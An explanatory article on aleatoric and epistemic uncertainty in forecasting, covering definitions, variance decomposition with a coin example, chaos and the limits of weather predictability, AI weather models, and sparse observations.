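# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in forecasting: chaos, sparse sensors and wrong models

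## What is the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty?

Aleatoric uncertainty, which engineers often call "aleatory", is the spread in outcomes that remains when a forecaster has settled on a model and its inputs and has no more information to gather. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. *Aleatoric* comes from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and *epistemic* from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

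Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a flipped coin will land on heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might reasonably give even odds in both cases. They could find the meaning of *kichwa* in a dictionary, but nothing they could look up would tell them how the coin will land.

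Most forecasts mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate might be badly wrong. Neither number shows how much evidence the forecaster had.

### Forecasts as probability distributions

The most complete kind of forecast is a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible outcomes. A forecast of rain tomorrow needs only one number, because the chance of a dry day is the remainder. A forecast of tomorrow's noon temperature needs a whole curve, which covers the range of possible temperatures. Over the past few decades, predictive distributions have replaced single best guesses in many applications in meteorology, climate science and economics (*Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, 2015).

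A weather model is too complicated for its predictive distribution to be written as a formula. Forecasting centres instead run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with different starting states, random draws or models, and use it as a sample from the distribution. If 36 of 51 members predict rain on Thursday, the raw forecast is about a 70% chance of rain. The spread of an ensemble is the standard deviation of its members around their mean. *Ensemble mean and spread*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), maps it for 50 members and a control run. Spread tends to grow with lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast looks. Forecasts also lose skill as lead time grows, and ECMWF attributes this to uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere when the forecast starts (initial-condition uncertainty) and to the model being only an approximation of the atmosphere.

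Ideally, a predictive distribution would equal the distribution that generates the outcomes, but nobody can observe that distribution, only one outcome on each occasion. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), like most of the field, therefore relies on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, rain should fall on about 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain. A forecaster who always gave the long-run average chance of rain would be calibrated but nearly useless, so among calibrated forecasts users prefer the more concentrated, or sharper, one. For ensembles, a quick check is the spread–skill ratio, which is the spread divided by the typical error of the ensemble mean. It is near 1 when spread matches error and below 1 when the ensemble is overconfident.

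A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, such as the rate at which cloud turns to rain. The posterior is the set of probabilities the forecaster gives to their possible values after seeing the data. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the real system. For example, a straight-line model is misspecified for points that lie on a curve, because the line stays straight whatever its slope and intercept.

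### From Pascal to machine learning

The distinction is nearly as old as the mathematics of probability. The philosopher Ian Hacking traced it in *The Emergence of Probability*, first published in 1975. Hacking (2006), in the chapter *Duality*, dates the birth of probability to the decade around 1660. Christiaan Huygens published the first textbook in 1657, and in 1662 the London merchant John Graunt drew the first extensive statistical inferences from records of deaths. Blaise Pascal worked on both kinds of uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) cite his work with Pierre de Fermat on how to share the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, where the result could differ each time the players resumed, and his wager on the existence of God, where the fact is already settled but the gambler doesn't know it.

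"Probability" can mean a degree of belief or the frequency with which something happens, and the mathematics works the same either way. Hacking asked why one word should cover both. In *The History of Emergences*, an essay review of Hacking's book, Daston (2007) lists four things that a "70 percent chance of rain" might mean. It could mean how certain the meteorologists are, how often it rained on similar days, how much of the day will be wet, or what share of well-informed meteorologists expect rain. The count of similar days comes closest to the official reading, though all four have had defenders. Critics have disputed Hacking's date for the emergence of probability. Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell found the relevant notion of evidence in ancient works on rhetoric and divination, and Hacking later acknowledged that their objection had force.

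Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* retells an example from Pierre-Simon Laplace in which the two meanings of probability give different answers. Someone is given a coin and told that it is biased, but not which way. The probability of heads as a degree of belief is one half, because there is no reason to favour either side, but as a frequency it is some unknown number other than one half.

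Engineers use probability for both kinds of uncertainty but keep the two separate. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which worked on earthquake risk, based its whole method on this separation. It defined aleatory uncertainty as inherent in a random phenomenon and epistemic uncertainty as the result of incomplete knowledge about the phenomenon. Machine learning took the vocabulary from engineering. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) identifies the main channels as a 2009 article by two structural engineers, Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, a 2017 paper by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, and the survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman. Mansfield and Christensen (2026), in *Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty quantification in weather and climate models*, have since sorted the traditional uncertainties of weather and climate modelling into the same two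 categories.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman gloss aleatoric uncertainty as "statistical" and epistemic uncertainty as "systematic", which will confuse physicists. In physics, a statistical error shrinks as the sample grows, but aleatoric uncertainty does not. For this reason, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) keeps the two pairs of terms separate and lists nothing as both statistical and aleatoric.

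### Source and reducibility

Writers use two definitions, often together. The first separates the two kinds of uncertainty by their source. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) describes aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. For example, the wind on a building varies from storm to storm regardless of who observes it. Engineers estimate this variation from a finite record, and a longer record would improve their estimate.

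The other definition is based on whether the uncertainty can be reduced. In Kendall and Gal's much-quoted version, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data", and aleatoric uncertainty is whatever remains. The two definitions agree for the wind and for many other cases.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic can depend on what the forecaster is able to measure. Suppose a forecaster predicts overnight fog from the evening temperature alone, and fog forms on half the nights when it is 5 °C. Ten more years of temperature readings won't change that proportion, so the uncertainty is aleatoric if the test is whether more data reduces it. But a humidity sensor would reduce it, because much of what looked like chance depends on how damp the air is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two overlapping classes of data points that separate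 when a second feature is added. They add that a model with more inputs is harder to fit, so epistemic uncertainty rises as aleatoric uncertainty falls. A definition based on "reducible" uncertainty therefore needs to specify which data the forecaster can collect. Young proves that without this specification, the usual definition and the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other.

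Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, define an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory if the modeller foresees no such possibility. Under this definition, the label depends on the modeller's situation and can change with it. For example, a forecaster with a humidity sensor on order and one without can correctly label the same uncertainty differently.

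Earthquake forecasting shows how much the split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty can depend on the choice of model. An analyst can treat future earthquakes in a region as random events with a constant average rate, or can model individual faults, each with an uncertain position, extent and state of stress. So little is known about such faults in the eastern United States that the total uncertainty is about the same either way. But the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel's review of the seismic committee's method, observes that much of the uncertainty that is aleatory in the first model becomes epistemic in the fault model. The panel also notes that the committee itself concedes that some leading thinkers, including Bruno de Finetti, recognise only one kind of uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge.

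Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's version seems the most useful of the three for a working forecaster, because it shows where effort might help. It doesn't treat the label as a fact about nature, so nobody can divide an uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts without first specifying the model and the information available.

### Splitting the variance

With the model settled, the division becomes arithmetic. Let x stand for what the forecaster knows about the case at hand, y for the outcome, D for the past data and θ for the model's parameters. For any single value of θ the model gives a distribution p(y | x, θ). Nobody knows θ exactly, so the forecaster averages these distributions, weighting each value of θ by its posterior probability p(θ | D):

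p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This formula combines both kinds of uncertainty into one distribution. The width of p(y | x, θ) for a fixed θ is aleatoric, and the width of the posterior is epistemic, but the two can't be told apart in the result. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two forecasters. One knows for certain that a coin is fair, and the other has no idea of its bias and considers every value equally likely. Both forecast heads with probability one half.

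The variance can recover the difference. Write m(θ) for the mean of y when the parameters are θ, and v(θ) for its variance. Since a variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, the mean of y² for a given θ is v(θ) + m(θ)². Averaging over the posterior gives

E[y²] = E[v(θ)] + E[m(θ)²]

and the overall mean of y is E[m(θ)]. Subtracting its square from both sides leaves

Var(y) = E[v(θ)] + ( E[m(θ)²] − E[m(θ)]² ) = E[v(θ)] + Var(m(θ))

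This is the law of total variance. The aleatoric part, E[v(θ)], is the variance within a parameter setting, averaged over all settings. The epistemic part, Var(m(θ)), is the variance of the mean across settings.

For example, two equally credible settings of a model might forecast tomorrow's temperature with means of 18 °C and 22 °C, each with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The variance within each setting is 4, which is the aleatoric part. The means each lie 2 °C from their average of 20 °C, so the variance between settings, the epistemic part, is also 4. The total variance is 8, giving a standard deviation of about 2.8 °C. Learning which setting was right would remove half of that variance.

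### A coin of unknown bias

A coin has an unknown probability of heads, θ. We start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Ten tosses give 7 heads and 3 tails. The posterior is then a Beta(8, 4) distribution, with density proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Its mean, 8/12 or two thirds, is the forecast probability of heads on the next toss.

Score heads as 1 and tails as 0. For a given θ the next toss has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ), so the two parts are

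aleatoric: E[θ(1 − θ)] = (8 × 4) / (12 × 13) ≈ 0.205

epistemic: Var(θ) = (8 × 4) / (12² × 13) ≈ 0.017

The two parts add up to 0.222 (two thirds times one third), the variance of a toss with a two-thirds chance of heads. Not knowing the coin's bias accounts for about 8% of that variance, so a forecaster might conclude that ten tosses were plenty.

Machine-learning researchers often divide entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, in the same way. In the standard form, which Young sets out, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the outcome given θ. The epistemic part is the mutual information between θ and the outcome, which is how much learning one would reduce uncertainty about the other on average. For this toss, the total of 0.918 bits divides into 0.861 aleatoric and 0.057 epistemic, a similar split to the one above.

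The epistemic part becomes larger than the aleatoric part if we forecast the number of heads in the next 100 tosses. For a given θ, the count has mean 100θ and variance 100θ(1 − θ). The aleatoric part is therefore 100 times its old value, or about 20.5. The epistemic part is the variance of 100θ, which is 100² times its old value, or about 171.

| Forecast | Total variance | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
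|---|---|---|---|
| Next toss, after 7 heads in 10 | 0.222 | 0.205 | 0.017 |
| Heads in next 100, after 7 heads in 10 | 191 | 20.5 | 171 |
| Heads in next 100, after 700 heads in 1,000 | 23.1 | 21.0 | 2.1 |

The luck of each toss is independent of the others, so much of it cancels over a long run. An error in the estimated bias affects every toss in the same direction. If θ is really 0.5 and not 0.67, the forecast overstates it for all 100 tosses, and more tosses within the forecast period won't average the error out. The two parts of the uncertainty are equal at 12 tosses, and beyond that ignorance of the bias is the larger part. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn of the same effect in engineering, where shared ignorance can make otherwise random events dependent.

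A forecaster who ignored the posterior and fixed θ at two thirds would get a variance of 22 for the 100 tosses. The range within two standard deviations of the mean would then be 57 to 76 heads, compared with 39 to 94 from the full calculation. More tosses beforehand would shrink the epistemic part of the variance. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, it falls to about 2, while the aleatoric part hardly changes.

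### Chaos, sparse sensors and wrong models

The coin is an easier case than weather or climate because we assume its model is right, the forecaster can toss it as often as they like, and nobody proposes to measure the flick of the thumb.

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small differences in its starting state grow until two forecasts that began almost alike have nothing in common. Standard equations of fluid motion are deterministic, so the resulting uncertainty comes from ignorance of the starting state and counts as epistemic when classified by source. When classified by reducibility, it looks aleatoric at long lead times if no instrument that anyone could build would measure the starting state precisely enough. Mansfield and Christensen list initial-condition uncertainty as aleatoric in their table, and write in the text that it arises from lack of knowledge combined with chaos,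 and that the distinction "is not sharp".

Sparse measurement causes a similar problem even without chaos. The air between two weather stations has a definite temperature that nobody has recorded. Uncertainty about that temperature is epistemic because another station there would measure it. With another decade of readings from the existing stations, the forecaster may learn how much the temperature there usually varies, but still not what it is today. A forecaster who can't afford a new station has to treat that variation as chance.

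Misspecification is a lack of knowledge, but the law of total variance doesn't measure it. Both terms in the law are averages over settings of one model. If every setting is wrong, more data can shrink the epistemic term towards zero while the forecast stays wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count uncertainty about the choice of model as epistemic, but say most methods ignore it. Measuring it would mean placing probabilities on whole families of models, which they consider impractical.

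## Is chaos randomness or ignorance?

In *A study of the predictability of a 28-variable atmospheric model* (1965), Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave three possible reasons why weather forecasts fail. The atmosphere might not be deterministic, so that its past and present don't fix its future. Observations might be too sparse or inexact to show what state it is in. Or the forecasting method might not behave as the atmosphere does. Lorenz doubted that indeterminism explained much of the error in the forecasts of the time. He conceded that people affect the atmosphere by digging lakes and clearing forests, so calling the atmosphere deterministic implies that human behaviour is deterministic too.

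Chaos makes it hard to tell whether a system is indeterministic or poorly observed, because a forecaster who measures a chaotic system's state slightly wrong will eventually predict it no better than if it were random.

### Sensitive dependence

Until the 19th century, physicists assumed that approximate knowledge of a system's starting state gives approximate knowledge of its later state. Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty* notes that they had little reason to doubt this, because it had worked so well for planets and comets. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, gave a simple counterexample. He used a computer to solve three equations, with no random terms, for a layer of fluid with a warm base and a cool top. The fluid turned over in one direction, then reversed, and kept reversing at seemingly irregular intervals. Lorenz showed that any bounded motion that never repeats is,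 for practical purposes, sensitive to tiny differences in its starting state.

Lorenz also gave a simpler rule that behaves in the same way. Take a number between 0 and 1. If it is below one half, double it. If it is above one half, double it and subtract the result from 2. Then repeat. Two starting values that differ by 0.001 develop as follows:

| Step | Starting from 0.200 | Starting from 0.201 | Gap |
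|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.864 | 0.064 |
| 9 | 0.400 | 0.912 | 0.512 |

The gap doubles at every step, and by step 9 it covers half the range. If someone knew the starting value only to the nearest hundredth, their forecast would fail a few steps earlier.

In the atmosphere, the main cause of this growth seems to be advection, in which moving air carries its own heat and momentum with it. Lorenz (1975) notes that advection appears in the equations as products of two variables, and that the same process allows fluids to become turbulent.

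The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast small errors grow on average. An error that starts at δ₀ has grown after time t to about

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

as long as it is still small. Its doubling time is ln 2 / λ. In the number rule above, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. A system that stays within bounds and has a positive exponent is chaotic.

The exponent is a long-run average, and errors can grow much faster or slower on a particular day. In Lorenz's 28-variable atmosphere, errors the size of ordinary observational errors took from a few days to a few weeks to become intolerable, depending on the circulation at the start. Forecasting centres use ensembles partly for this reason. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that an ensemble's spread stays relatively small when the atmosphere is in a predictable state and becomes relatively large when it isn't.

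### How much time a better measurement buys

Suppose that the error in a forecast starts at 1% of its maximum and doubles every two days. The maximum is the typical difference between two states of the atmosphere picked at random, so a forecast with an error that large is no better than a guess. To reach it, the error has to grow a hundredfold. The exponent is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day, so this takes

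ln(100) / 0.35 ≈ 13 days

With instruments ten times as accurate, the error would start at 0.1% of its maximum and take just under 20 days to reach it. Each tenfold improvement would extend the forecast by the same amount, less than 7 days. A 30-day forecast would need a starting error about 330 times smaller than the original one. These figures are approximate because real errors grow more slowly as they approach their maximum.

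Under these assumptions, the forecast has no final limit, because ten times the precision always adds another week. If "epistemic" means reducible, the uncertainty is therefore epistemic at every lead time, although reducing it soon becomes impractical.

### The "real" butterfly effect

Lorenz came to a more pessimistic conclusion in 1969. His 1963 equations don't describe how motions of different sizes affect each other. Cyclones a thousand kilometres across contain clouds, which contain turbulent eddies. Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, recounts Lorenz's argument that errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double about every three days, errors in clouds double faster, and errors in eddies faster still. Errors in the small motions then spread to the large ones.

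Palmer works through what this means for a forecasting centre. Imagine that its observations are perfect but its model divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 km wide and treats the air in each box as uniform. Its forecasts are good for 7 days. The centre buys a bigger computer and halves the width of the boxes. If errors at the newly resolved scale grow twice as fast as those at the old one, the improvement adds 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. After three halvings the boxes are 1.25 km wide and the forecasts are good for about 13 days. With infinitely many halvings the total is

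7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

The forecast horizon is finite no matter how detailed the observations are. Lorenz wrote that two nearly identical states diverge within a time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the sensitive dependence of the 1963 equations, where a small enough initial error always allows a longer forecast. With the values Lorenz chose, his model gave a forecast range of about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest motions.

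How much forecast time each halving adds depends on how the atmosphere's kinetic energy is divided among motions of different sizes. ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017) gives a scaling argument. If the energy at wavenumber k is proportional to k^(−p), the time an error takes to spread from one size of motion to the next, twice as large, is proportional to k^(−(3−p)/2). Halving the size of the motion doubles k, so each halving adds 2^(−(3−p)/2) times as much time as the one before. For p = 5/3, the classic value for turbulence, that factor is 0.63, and the whole series adds up to about 2.7 times its first term. For p = 3 the factor is 1, so every halving adds the same amount of time and the horizon has no limit.

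In the atmosphere, the slope p is near 3 for weather systems and near 5/3 for smaller motions. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the 1969 model is that Lorenz emphasised results with the 5/3 slope at the scale of weather systems, where theory and observation favour 3. The objection affects the length of the horizon but doesn't remove the limit, because whether the series converges depends on the smallest motions, where the slope is 5/3. In a thesis that used simplified turbulence models, Leung found that the steeper slope at large scales damps the fast growth of errors at slightly smaller scales. The fast growth may appear only once global models resolve motions a few kilometres across.

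In practice, errors in the large-scale motions may matter more than errors in the small ones. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the starting errors in ensemble forecasts of two winter storms were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that such errors, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest scales, may often limit forecasts of regional weather. Better measurements of the large-scale flow would reduce that part of the uncertainty, so it is epistemic on either definition.

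### Where the two-week limit comes from

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit on weather forecasting to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though popular accounts usually credit Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks. An error growing at that rate increases only about sevenfold in two weeks, so the limit assumed a much larger starting error than the 1% in the example above.

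Vonich and Hakim list later estimates, most of which are a little longer. A 2019 study found that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In experiments with models fine enough to represent convection, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Ensembles, which average out some of the random error, have kept some skill to about 23 days. These figures measure different things. An average over many forecasts can keep some skill after the individual forecasts have lost theirs, and a forecast can beat a guess without being good enough to use.

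### The six-week forecast of October 2026

In October 2026 several outlets reported a model that could forecast the weather up to six weeks ahead. *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026, in *Popular Science*) presented it as a challenge to 50 years of chaos theory. The research behind the story is *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026).

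The method predicts weekly averages and totals, not daily weather. For each place, it gives the probability that the week's mean temperature, mean air pressure or total rain and snow will fall into each of five bands, chosen so that past weather fell into each equally often. Guan and colleagues tested it on days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32, so the main results don't extend to six weeks.

It also corrects other models. It takes an ensemble from an existing weather model, compares that model's past forecasts with what happened, and learns how to adjust the probabilities for each place and time of year. It then blends in recent observations and the long-run climate. In ECMWF's competition for forecasts at this range, an entry built this way came first for every variable and both weeks in autumn 2025. The precipitation forecasts from all six national and international centres in the comparison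 did worse than the long-run average.

The method doubled the average score of ECMWF's AI model, but only from 0.03, on a scale Guan and colleagues use where 0 is as good as the long-run average and 1 is perfect. In *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out* (Winn, 2026), co-author Judah Cohen describes the results as "time averaged forecasts" and says he never completely believed in the two-week limit, because the atmosphere keeps returning to a few favoured patterns.

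This is consistent with chaos theory, because unpredictable day-to-day variation partly cancels in a weekly mean, much as luck does over 100 coin tosses. Lorenz had already found that some statistical quantities in his 28-variable model remained predictable after the detailed pattern was lost. But the result shows that forecasters can mistake model error for chaos. At three or four weeks, part of the uncertainty was systematic model error, which Guan and colleagues could remove by studying old forecasts.

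### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit more directly. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. They asked whether there is a starting state from which GraphCast follows the real weather for much longer than usual. Most predictability studies instead measure how long two runs of a model take to diverge from slightly different starting states.

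They began each search with the ERA5 state for a particular date, ran the forecast, and compared it with the weather that followed. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could trace the error back through every six-hour step and calculate which small changes to the starting state would reduce it. They made those changes and ran the forecast again, up to 100 times. They fitted the first two days this way, then the first five, and so on up to 14 days. They repeated the search for 732 starting times, two a day through 2020.

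At ten days, the optimised forecasts had on average 86% less squared error than forecasts from the original states. The smallest reduction among the 732 forecasts was 77%. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim extended the search to 32 days with more precise arithmetic. Those forecasts of the large-scale flow had detectable skill to 33 days and stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill until about day 27.

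Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method uses the weather of the following weeks to choose the starting state. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and describe the result as an existence proof. Their changes to the starting state were about as large as typical errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, so the optimised states are plausible. But the changes could have brought the starting state closer to the truth or cancelled out a fault in GraphCast.

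To tell these apart, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei with a different design. If the states were closer to the truth, both models should have benefited about equally. The benefit to Pangu-Weather peaked at day 4, when its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of this gap arose because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting times that GraphCast uses and has no input for vertical motion. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the gain was specific to GraphCast. In an earlier trial on a single heatwave, however, both models had similar gains.

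A forecaster without hindsight could expect a much smaller improvement. When Vonich and Hakim added the average of their 732 sets of changes to each of the original starting states, the error over 30 days fell by only 1–2%. In their review *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) accept that optimised starting states can extend predictability within AI models, but add that the technique does "not remove the nonlinear limits imposed by chaotic dynamics".

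### AI weather models without butterflies

GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for finding the limit of predictability. If small-scale errors set the two-week limit, a model in which those errors don't grow would be predictable for longer than the atmosphere is.

Tobias Selz and George Craig, of the German Aerospace Center, tested this for Pangu-Weather in 2023, in an experiment that Palmer describes. They started pairs of forecasts from states that differed by about as much as today's observational errors, then repeated the runs with the differences divided by 1,000. The tiny differences grew very rapidly in a physics-based model, starting with the smallest motions, but not in Pangu-Weather. Palmer suggests that the network had no chance to learn this rapid growth. Errors at the smallest scales are already nearly as large as they can get in the weather analyses used to train it,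 so the training data contain no examples of them growing.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the problem to coarse-grained training data, which leave out small, fast motions or some of the variables. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that Lorenz devised as a simple model of the atmosphere. In their version, 8 slow variables represent the large-scale circulation and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks of the same design, some on the slow variables alone and some on both sets, with long, medium or short intervals between training snapshots.

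The network with the coarsest data, which covered only the slow variables at long intervals, behaved like today's AI weather models. It forecast the slow variables well, and its errors grew at the same modest rate whatever their size. The network with complete data reproduced something like the butterfly effect, and its forecasts were about seven times worse. In the true equations, the Lyapunov exponent is about the same for the slow and fast variables because the fast ones drive the growth of errors in both. In the network with the coarsest data, the exponent was about one-eighth as large, so errors took about eight times as long to double.

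Hassanzadeh and colleagues then separately tested the four networks that make up Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. As the step shortened from 24 hours to 1, tiny differences grew faster, and the range of skilful forecasts dropped from 9.3 days to 2.0. This evidence is weaker than the Lorenz 96 results. The 1-hour network has to take 24 steps to cover a day, and each step can add error, so the loss of skill may not come entirely from finer data. In Lorenz 96 they avoided this problem by comparing networks with the same step and different variables. The 1-hour network also produced more variation at the smallest scales than the real data contain, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that its behaviour is the true butterfly effect.

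Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the trade-off to which motions each kind of model represents. A physics-based model that represents small motions also carries the errors in them. A network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small motions on large ones without representing them individually. They found further support by training networks to run backwards. One could reconstruct past weather with skill to 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. In the real atmosphere this ought to be practically impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences, and reversing those processes makes small errors grow rapidly.

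Vonich and Hakim's own test confirmed that GraphCast also lacks the rapid early growth. They argue that this may not be a fault. Their forecasts followed the real atmosphere for a month, so small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on the large-scale flow. That would fit Durran and Gingrich's findings on storms. But Vonich and Hakim had fitted the starting states to that month's weather, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be for a genuine forecast.

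For an ensemble, the missing growth matters most when the starting differences are small. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI and physics-based ensembles spread at similar rates when those differences are as large as today's observational errors. When the differences are much smaller, the AI ensemble stays too narrow. A forecasting centre that used an AI ensemble to estimate the value of better instruments would therefore greatly overestimate how much further ahead they would let it forecast.

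Newer AI models generate their ensembles by adding random noise inside the network, and are trained to match the spread to the real range of outcomes. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran four of these models from one date in June 2021, with 50 members each, and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. At scales of at least 4,000 km, the spread grew realistically in all four. At about 400 km, one model, NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's variance, and its variance stayed lower throughout. The other three started with about the right amount, so they had no growth to reproduce at that scale. A single date is limited evidence, but it shows that an ensemble can have a realistic spread overall without the process that produces it in the atmosphere.

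Beucler and colleagues describe the random noise in such ensembles as aleatoric and differences between versions of the network as epistemic. Because all the members start from the same state, any allowance for uncertainty about that state has to come through the noise. That uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, even if a better set of instruments would have reduced it.

### Three ways to classify chaos

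The oldest view is that chaos is ignorance. Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, so that nothing would be uncertain to it. *The transcendental character of determinism* states that in classical mechanics the masses, the forces and the initial conditions determine the history of an isolated system of particles. On this view, probability describes only what the forecaster doesn't know. Chaos doesn't refute this, since the number rule above always gives the same result from exactly the same start.

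This view depends on exact knowledge, though, and the real butterfly effect makes that requirement much stricter. With the 1963 equations, reducing the starting error always extends the forecast, so the forecaster can keep getting closer to Laplace's intellect. If Lorenz was right in 1969, any starting error, however small, limits the forecast to about two weeks, and only an error of exactly zero would remove the limit. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, strictly have this property.

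Others regard chaos as aleatoric for any observer, because all measurements have finite precision. Lorenz noted in 1963 that his conclusions about very-long-range forecasts "do not depend upon whether or not the atmosphere is deterministic". The number rule shows why. Suppose the starting value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and an instrument records only whether each value is above or below one half. The rule stretches each half of the range over the whole range, so whatever the earlier readings were, the next value is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The readings therefore have exactly the same statistics as tosses of a fair coin.

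A finer instrument doesn't remove the randomness. If it sorts the values into 1,024 equal slots, each reading narrows the next one down to two neighbouring slots, which are equally likely. The forecaster can now see about ten steps ahead, but each step still adds as much uncertainty as a coin toss. Charlotte Werndl, a philosopher of science, has shown that for many chaotic systems, some random process fits the observations as well as the deterministic equations do, at whatever precision the observer has. A forecaster who prefers the deterministic description therefore needs some reason beyond the observations, such as the success of the same physical laws elsewhere.

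On a third view, whether uncertainty counts as randomness or ignorance depends on the resolution of the model. Palmer argues that any computer version of the fluid equations must be indeterministic, because it leaves out motions whose effects no fixed formula can reproduce. Since 1999 forecasters have increasingly represented those motions with random numbers. A model with boxes 10 km wide treats the turbulence inside a thundercloud as random, but a model with much smaller boxes would calculate it from its starting state, and the uncertainty would become ignorance of that state. The National Academies panel found the same shift when geologists replaced random earthquakes in their models with individual faults.

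The third view fits the evidence best, provided the forecaster also specifies the lead time and the quantity being forecast. A forecaster can reasonably treat uncertainty about the starting state as epistemic when predicting tomorrow's temperature, and as chance when predicting the weather on a particular afternoon four weeks from now. The mean temperature of that week is different because Guan and colleagues improved forecasts of it without new measurements.

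## How do sparse sensors make a forecast uncertain?

The size of the error in a forecast's starting state depends largely on the sensors, and chaos governs how quickly that error grows. A global weather model with boxes 10 km wide has about 5 million columns of air. If each column has 100 levels, with five variables at each level, the model needs about 2.5 billion starting numbers. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports that satellites, aircraft, balloons, radar and ground stations supply millions of observations every six hours, so most of the 2.5 billion numbers have no corresponding measurement. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017) treats this shortage as normal for the field and concludes that forecasters have to rely heavily on the model.

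### Noise, gaps and mismatched scales

Instrument noise is the error of the measuring device itself. A thermometer with a typical error of 1 °C might read 11.3 °C or 12.8 °C when the air around it is 12 °C. Averaging the readings of four such thermometers placed side by side would halve the typical error, provided their errors are independent. Averaging would not remove an error that all four share, such as one caused by poor shielding from the sun.

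Gaps are the places and variables that nobody measures. Extra thermometers at an existing station reveal little about the temperature in the next valley. To reduce that uncertainty, a forecaster needs a sensor in the valley, or one whose readings vary closely with the temperature there. Some variables have gaps almost everywhere. Gupta and colleagues trained a neural network, HealDA, to estimate the state of the atmosphere directly from observations. Satellites gave it plenty of information about temperature and humidity, but it had to infer geopotential, which is closely related to the height of a pressure surface, from other variables. Halfway up the atmosphere, HealDA's geopotential estimates differed from ERA5 about twice as much as those in ECMWF's operational analysis did. For temperature and wind near the ground, the two sets of differences were much closer in size.

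The third problem is that a sensor such as a thermometer measures conditions at a point, while a model holds an average over a whole box. *On the representation error in data assimilation* (Janjić, Bormann and colleagues, 2018) calls the resulting mismatch representation error and distinguishes it from instrument error. Even a perfect barometer at the centre of a strong tropical cyclone will usually read much lower than the forecast, because the model smooths out the core. In air-quality forecasting, representation error is much larger than instrument error. For example, a monitor beside a busy Paris road records sharp peaks in carbon monoxide that a model with 25 km boxes can't reproduce.

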